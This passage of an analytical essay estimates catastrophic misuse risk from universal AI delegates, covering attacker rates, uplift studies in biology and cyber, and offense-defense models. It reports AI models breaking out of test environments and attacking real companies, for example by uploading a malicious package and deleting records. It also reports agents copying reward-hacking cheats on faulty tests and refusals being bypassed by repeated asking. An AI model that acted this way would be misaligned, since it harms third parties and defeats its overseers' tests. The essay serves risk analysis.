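Most of the evidence about p concerns terrorists and murderers. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. This shows that well-funded groups sometimes want weapons of mass destruction, but not that they want to destroy civilization. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) write in *Existential Terrorism* that Aum wanted to incite an apocalyptic war. *Who shapes global risk* describes a different interpretation by the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of the cult. He concluded that they expected outsiders to start a nuclear war and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan.

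Most terrorists would have no use for a doomsday weapon. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could hardly have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Torres finds more danger in fanatics who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, environmentalists who want humans gone for the sake of the biosphere, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible. Torres adds negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimizing suffering, because painlessly ending all life would end all suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

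*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates four aims these people may have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global war, and causing extinction. Devastation in Bostrom's sense requires far less than extinction, so the apocalyptic residual could include someone like Kaczynski, who wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humans to die out. Studies of people who want to kill everyone therefore leave out part of the residual.

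However, what people say they would do is a poor guide to how many would do it. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that he would sacrifice himself to press a button that killed millions, but saying so did not test whether he would. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 held an ideology according to which it would be better if nobody were born, but he used a conventional bomb. He may not have wanted to do more, or he may have had no way to.

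Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. A handful is far fewer than 8,000. Ten attempts a year, with s at one in 10,000, would give a yearly chance of only 0.1 percent. They also find the difficulty of the task somewhat reassuring. At present, an attack on this scale would probably take several people who all shared an ideology that calls for it, and few ideologies do. A delegate would weaken this protection by reducing the need for recruits.

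The most useful numbers come from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI. Righetti estimates how many people would try, alone or in a very small group, to make a virus that could cause an epidemic. The yearly rates are about 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million among those with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 0.01 per million among others. Righetti expects the two lower rates to double if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, so p would rise as attempts became easier.

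Applying some of these rates to all 8 billion people is crude, but it shows how much depends on p:

| Share who try each year | Attempts a year | Yearly chance of a success if s is 1 in 10,000 | s that holds the yearly chance to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million (Bostrom's figure) | 8,000 | 55% | 1.3 per million |
| 0.3 per million (Righetti, biology PhDs) | 2,400 | 21% | 4.2 per million |
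| 0.02 per million (Righetti, people without science degrees, with AI coaching) | 160 | 1.6% | 63 per million |
| 0.01 per million (Righetti, the same people without it) | 80 | 0.8% | 126 per million |

Bostrom's figure and Righetti's are closer than they look, because one in a million spread over 50 years is 0.02 per million a year. A country of 340 million people with ten shooting massacres a year would have a similar rate, about 0.03 per million. Shooters usually choose a weapon that is easy to get, so their numbers are some guide to how many people will kill strangers when it takes little skill. But many of them might not want to kill millions, and others who would like to kill millions may not bother with a gun.

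Righetti also considers how soon attackers give up. Of those willing to spend one month on a biological attack, about 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. If delegates reduced a year's work to three months, four times as many people would last long enough to finish. This would raise s even if p stayed the same.

### Why have such attacks been so rare?

Sceptics argue that people have long had dangerous tools and have hardly used them. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions among life scientists in Switzerland, most of whom rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They observed that many of the tools of biotechnology had been available for years, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only large-scale misuse of research. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely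 unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, because their ambition has always far exceeded their capability.

The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* gives the opposite explanation for the same record. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The claim about motive is an opinion, but it is compatible with the record. Attacks could be few because p is low or because s is low, and we can't tell which by counting successful attacks.

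Righetti estimates that about 33,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could already synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. If one in a million of them tried each year, there would be about 0.8 attempts in 25 years, so it would not be surprising if nobody had tried. Righetti thinks that people with less training bring the total to about 400,000. At the same rate, this larger group would make about ten attempts in 25 years, and someone would probably have noticed at least one. The lack of known attempts is therefore some evidence that p is below one in a million among people who have the skill. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, especially if, as Amodei suspects, skilled people are less inclined to mass murder.

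The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about how much skill it takes to reproduce a virus. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to do it outside their specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources. If the second group is right, the sceptics have a much better case, because millions of people could already have made a pathogen and chose not to.

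Other sceptics think attention to lone attackers is misplaced. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes the biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organized groups. *Who shapes global risk* likewise argues that governments and large companies create most of the danger.

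Sandberg and Nelson (2020) explain in *Who Should We Fear More* when this would be true. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of hard steps, and more powerful attackers are likelier to succeed at each. In an invented example, a government has an 80 percent chance at each step, a lone attacker has a 10 percent chance, and there are a million lone attackers for every such government. With ten steps, the government is about 1,000 times more likely to be the culprit than all the lone attackers together. With two steps, the lone attackers could expect 10,000 successes and the government fewer than one. So the sceptics may well be right about today's risks, but their argument depends on the task staying long and difficult, and delegates would make it shorter and easier.

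### Attempts that are not independent

The basic formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is unrealistic, particularly if millions of people use copies of the same delegate. A trick that gets past one copy's refusals would probably work on all of them, and a working recipe could spread online within hours.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the defences against a pathogen stop every attack, and a 10 percent chance that a flaw lets through one attempt in 1,000. The average value of s is still one in 10,000, and putting that average into the formula gives 55 percent for the first year. But the real chance is only about 10 percent, because the 8,000 attackers almost certainly succeed if the flaw exists and certainly fail if it does not. If the 55 percent were an independent risk each year, civilization would have only about a one in 3,000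 chance of lasting a decade, but if everything depends on one flaw, the total risk stays near 10 percent however long people wait. The 63 percent per century calculated above also assumes independent yearly risks, so it does not apply if someone gives a yearly risk of 1 percent mainly because they are unsure whether cheap recipes exist at all.

Correlation between attempts increases the risk when devastation requires hundreds of successes. With 8,000 attempts in a year and a success rate s known to be 3 percent, the chance of at least 300 successes is one in 10,000. But if s is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, that chance rises to about one half, even though the average is still 3 percent.

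Attacks can also inspire other attacks. Bostrom expects that after the first city was destroyed, people everywhere would think of doing the same, so p would rise just when society was least able to cope. But police would become more alert, which would lower s. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and neither would matter if the first successful attack killed billions.

### People who mean well

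Accidents alone could cause a catastrophe. Torres imagines that 500 people have access to a doomsday button and that each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is about 99 percent. If 8 billion people had such a button, each person's chance of pressing it by accident would have to be below one in 800 billion per decade to keep the total risk below 1 percent.

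People can also cause harm through actions they believe will help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016) examines cases in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants the best for all and has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. Even if most members realize that the action is harmful, one who misjudges it can go ahead. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone mistaken enough to act. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

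If each of N people has a chance e of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − e)^N. If the true value of the action is −1 and each person's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is then about half with four people and 58 percent with five.

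Among 8 billion people, someone is likely to make even a very obvious mistake. If the true value were −6 on the same scale, about one person in a billion would misjudge it, so roughly eight people would go ahead. The value would have to be about −7 before the chance that anyone acted fell to 1 percent. In reality, few people would consider any particular action, but gross errors would also be more common than a normal distribution implies.

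The basic formula can also include well-meaning people. Let q be the share of people who consider a risky project in a given year, such as releasing an engineered organism to wipe out a disease. Let e be the share of those people who wrongly judge their project safe and go ahead, and let h be the chance that such a project devastates civilization if carried out. The average number of catastrophes per year is then N·p·s + N·q·e·h. Suppose that one person in 1,000 considers such a project, one in 100,000 of those wrongly judges it safe, and one in 100 of the projects carried out is disastrous. Then 8 million people consider a project and 80 go ahead, which adds an average of 0.8 catastrophes a year. In this invented example, those 80 people pose as much risk as 8,000 mostly incompetent murderers, and the two groups together bring the yearly chance of catastrophe to about 80 percent.

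Idealists should be easier to stop, since they would want to know if they were wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such people share their reasoning, defer to the group, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one of their examples, a person should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 when one other person could also act, or 1 when three others could. Delegates could do these calculations for their principals and consult one another quickly. But if everyone relied on the same model, people's errors would no longer be independent. Although fewer people would act on a private misjudgement, a single error by the model could mislead millions at once.

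*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. This is a good reason not to apply such a rule to everything, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes, because history contains only the mistakes that civilization survived. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses the more hopeful possibility that sensible people will notice when others could have acted and did not, and will take this as a warning. That should help with old ideas that many people have already rejected, but much less with a project that somebody's delegate had only just invented, because nobody else would have had the chance to reject it.

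## How much has AI so far added to one person's power to do harm?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means, such as an ordinary internet search. It can make the world more dangerous in two ways. If AI teaches novices something that thousands of experts can already do, the number of capable attackers rises, but the worst attack is no worse than before. If AI lets one person do what used to take an organization, the worst harm that a single attacker can cause also rises.

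Studies in biology mostly measure how much AI helps novices, so they are mainly evidence about how many people could carry out an attack. In tests of computer attacks, the AI usually works alone, so the results come closer to showing what one person could do with an AI that follows instructions.

### Biology on paper

AI does extremely well on written questions about biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of practical virology troubleshooting on which a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even in their own specialties. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested more than 30 models and concluded in December 2025 that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry,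 according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

These scores measure what the AI can do, not what people can do with it. To test the latter, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult written and programming problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task under one of these conditions.

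Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The study was small and only partly randomized, and participants knew whether they had AI, so the exact multiple is doubtful. But those flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude 4 had notably improved people's performance on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

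### Biology in the laboratory

Practical work has produced a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

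Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

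The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are therefore compatible with both no uplift and substantial uplift. They count against a fourfold improvement in this kind of work, which lies well outside the interval.

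In the earlier example, 80 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, gave a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.8 percent. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk would be 1.1 percent, and if it made each attempt 4.16 times as likely to succeed, 3.3 percent. A small advantage at each task might also multiply over a long project. If AI made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, they would be nearly three times as likely to complete all three. But Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people only about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, perhaps because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

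This calculation assumes that an attack resembles the trial, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. AI might help more in a real attack, which requires planning that the trial omitted, or it might help less because a longer project gives a novice more chances to fail.

### Why the results differ

This is partly because a novice often can't tell when the AI is wrong. An expert can reject a bad answer or ask a better question. The questions in biology tests are also usually written by experts, in technical language. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group,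 but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Novices also used the models badly. In the written study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to examine. But simply using AI more does not seem to have helped, since the heaviest users did no better at growing cells.

Finally, some skills are hard to explain in text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work.

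A superintelligent delegate would presumably make far fewer mistakes. It could ask for photographs unprompted, or watch through a camera and correct the person's technique. Clumsy hands and the need for materials and time would still limit what the person could do, but the trial is poor evidence that delegates would give little uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is better evidence that a high score on a written test does not translate directly into laboratory skill.

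Neither study shows whether AI could help an expert design something worse than existing pathogens. A novice who succeeds at a known procedure only adds to the number of people who can do it. To measure a rise in the worst possible harm, researchers would have to study experts attempting something new. That research would be dangerous, and publishing it would be even more so.

### Breaking into computers

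A computer attack needs no laboratory, so an AI can carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend. Both succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, so the test was barely hard enough to measure their ability.

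AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The target was easy in some respects, since the AI started with access to the network and nobody was defending it.

The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results show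 what kind of attack a person with little hacking skill could launch if the AI agreed to carry it out.

OpenAI calls its own threshold for this kind of ability Critical. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. In September, it designated Astra the first model to do so, the news site OODA Loop reported.

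Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reached a more limited conclusion. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It scored 100 percent at attacking simulated networks but 52 percent at evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51 percent. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened" or may have tested the model differently. Either way, it is less certain that AI can defeat the best-protected systems than that it can defeat ordinary ones.

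If today's models can do something, a superintelligence presumably could as well. The successes in these tests therefore show the least that delegates could do, and a superintelligence might succeed where today's models failed. The tests are weaker evidence of how much damage would follow. Breaking into one company's network is very far from killing 15 percent of the world's people, and no cyber range includes the hospitals, banks and power companies that would be trying to recover from a real attack.

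### From one capable model to many capable people

Developers try to keep this ability away from attackers. OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving disallowed help with cyberattacks, and found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of working, eight attempts would give the attacker a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation may exaggerate the danger, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky.

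With open weights, an attacker faces few of these obstacles. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with older closed ones. In July 2026, the open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas for most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. A long run on a cyber range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $85 with the closed models.

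Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Abilities that were available only under a developer's supervision in June were therefore available without it about five months later. Each new closed model increases the worst harm one attacker could do, and the open models that follow make roughly the same harm possible for many more people.

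### Who has attacked anyone with AI?

Some of the clearest public cases come from Anthropic, which looks for misuse of its own service. In August 2025 it described a single criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. That November, the company reported what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so it does not show what one private person could do.

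Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people try to use AI for harm. They are less useful for measuring how much AI helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without it. They also leave out anyone who escaped Anthropic's notice or used an open model on a private computer.

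The largest theft of 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate AI's contribution from the attackers' own. In late October, hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denied it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account of how the attackers prepared for five months. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned about his work and his colleagues. In September, they posed as a company that did not exist and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. He went through several rounds of interviews, including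 a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

AI appears in the account only on 20 October, when the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then took other cryptocurrencies. AI helped with an important step, but the tool belonged to the victim, and the attackers might have found another way without it. The attackers themselves supplied the patience, the false company and the people who conducted the interviews. After the theft, they moved the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, which may or may not have involved AI.

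The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI has given individuals the power of a state-backed group. It is more useful for showing which tasks a superintelligent delegate would have to take over from such a group. The delegate could probably research the employees, write the malware, impersonate an executive on video and keep working for five months, in which case one person might be able to do what this group did. Even that would be far from civilizational devastation, since $6.3 billion is less than 0.01 percent of a year's world output, and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it by 3 November.

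### Harm that nobody asked for

An AI acting for someone could also do harm that the person never wanted. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected.

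In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

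In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once its reasoning concluded they were real, although reruns suggested it stopped partly by luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it could not abort its task.

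Anthropic studied the first three incidents in depth and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise. The company believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its released products would have added protection.

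OpenAI's models have behaved in similar ways to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

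These incidents matter for universal delegates because the number of opportunities for such harm depends on how many tasks delegates do, not on how many people are malicious or careless. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. If 8 billion delegates each did one task a day and misbehaved at the same rate, there would be more than 100 such break-ins every day. The rate is very unreliable for this purpose because most of the transcripts came from Anthropic's own training and testing. The calculation shows only that a failure can be extremely rare per task and still happen many times a day. None of the four incidents came close to a catastrophe, so little can be inferred about the chance of one from the number of break-ins.

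It is also hard to predict from these incidents how a stronger delegate would behave. A model's successors usually keep its abilities, but training can make them more or less reckless. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

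### When agents copy one another

All the incidents that Anthropic assessed involved an agent working alone. Billions of delegates would presumably see one another's work, and bad behaviour might then spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

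Seven percent of agents running one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. But when the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat still cheated.

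Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

The experiments give a reason to doubt that delegates would make mistakes independently. If one delegate found a dangerous shortcut and others could see that it worked, many might adopt it before anyone noticed. But passing a faulty programming test hurts nobody, and agents that copy a harmless cheat might still refuse to copy something deadly. Delegates working privately for different people might also see much less of one another's work than teammates do.

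The results also varied greatly between models. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An earlier study that Vaid cites found the opposite, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Copying therefore does not seem unavoidable for AI agents, but nobody can yet predict which ones would do it.

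## Could everyone's delegates defend against the few attackers?

If everyone had a delegate, nearly all the delegates would belong to people who want civilization to survive. These delegates could look for flaws in software, design vaccines and watch for outbreaks. Whether that would be enough depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is what attackers must spend to cause a given harm relative to what defenders must spend to prevent it. Defenders could outnumber attackers by a million to one and still lose if protection cost ten million times as much as an attack.

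### Why wide access might make people safer

Zuckerberg's case depends on a balance of power, in which people with competing interests check one another. Meta's August essay offers two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. Likewise, one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could probably break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, people would use them to strengthen every system.

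He also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and so to get much more intelligence out of the same models. Defenders would sometimes have better models too. He cites open-source software as a precedent, which he says has proven more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the attacker enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He prefers technology that protects potential victims ("armor the sheep") to technology that hunts down attackers. He also complains that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power watching everyone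 could prevent disaster.

Vitalik Buterin calls this programme defensive acceleration. In Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he includes fortifications, resilient infrastructure such as the Starlink satellite network, and protection against disease. This kind of defence doesn't require identifying the attacker, since an air filter works without anyone knowing who released a virus or why. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in 30 years than in three because civilization would have longer to prepare, so he is not arguing for a quick release to everyone.

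### From a courtroom to a pandemic

The lawyer example works because court rules limit the conflict. Both sides must argue before a judge, neither can attack the other directly, and the loser can often appeal. The cybersecurity example has no judge, but a company can restore its files from a backup and fix the flaw, so it is better prepared for the next attack.

Much of this is missing in a pandemic. A delegate could tell its principal to stay at home, but could not stop an infection from spreading among other people. It might design a vaccine, but somebody would then have to test, manufacture and inject it. Deaths also could not be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

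Casey Newton makes a related objection in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, his Platformer column on Zuckerberg's essay. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor.) He writes that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does say that people should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That is sensible when the first examples are small, but the first successful engineered plague could kill a billion people.

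Zuckerberg does not rely on rival delegates alone in biology. He also wants controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute takes this as a concession, arguing that a strategy with an exemption for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable against cyberattacks either. This seems too strong, since software is easier to repair than people are. But the exemption does mean that the balance of power offers the least protection where a single attack could do the most damage.

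### One gap is enough

The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that defenders have to cover every route to catastrophe, while an attacker can choose whichever one they have neglected. An attacker could release two pandemics in a country prepared for one. To get past a missile shield, an attacker could build faster missiles or more of them, or leave a bomb in a shipping container near Washington. Even if DNA screening and outbreak monitoring fully protected against ordinary pathogens, attackers could switch to mirror bacteria or tiny armed drones.

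The post claims that spending on defence would have to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on offence grows only linearly. It gives no derivation, and the claim is doubtful for protections that work against many threats. An air filter that removes one virus will usually remove another, so a second airborne pandemic need not double the cost of filtration, although it might well require a second vaccine. Even without exponential growth, attackers would keep their basic advantage, because they would need only one unprotected route to a weapon that could kill billions.

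Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that it is better to armour potential victims than to hunt attackers when people have the choice, but thinks that sometimes they don't. For example, societies hunt murderers because they couldn't feasibly give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He would decide case by case. Catastrophic weapons are a harder problem than murder, because police usually catch a murderer after the crime, and society survives the murders they fail to prevent. Where no armour is available against such weapons, somebody would have to stop a mass killer before the attack.

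### What happens when both sides invest more

Whether defenders can close every gap depends partly on how many gaps there are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for undiscovered flaws in software. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, and the defenders' effort is enough to find D. Neither side knows where the other is looking, and the defenders fix whatever they find. As long as neither side can find more than N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

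A × (N − D) / N

This is the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defenders have missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Expected flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defenders, because they have already fixed most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where a defender with enough troops can hold the whole border.

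They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. Second, defenders must have enough resources to fully protect every point. Third, until they do, the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point must fail overall. The second condition is the most doubtful for a world of delegates, because nobody knows how many points there are.

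In this model, Zuckerberg's extra computing power would help the defenders rather little until they had found most of the flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, the attacker finds 10 and the defenders, with ten times the effort, find 100. On average, the attacker would still have nine usable flaws. If the defenders found 990, the attacker would have only 0.1 on average. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that the advantage of more computing power may disappear when a task has a performance ceiling, because the extra power then stops improving performance.

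If everyone had a delegate, defenders might do better than the model predicts, because it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Copies of the same delegate would probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours defenders, since they would more often have fixed whatever the attacker found.

But the model leaves out new flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) adds repeated rounds of testing and repair. If the number of possible attacks is finite, each unblocked attack has at least some fixed chance of being found in each round, and repairs last, then defenders will eventually block every attack. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 10 percent chance per round, 116 rounds are enough to give defenders a 99 percent chance of having blocked them all. If new attacks keep becoming possible,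 defenders can still block each one eventually, but at any given moment some attack may remain open, and an attacker needs only one.

### Does the balance ever really change?

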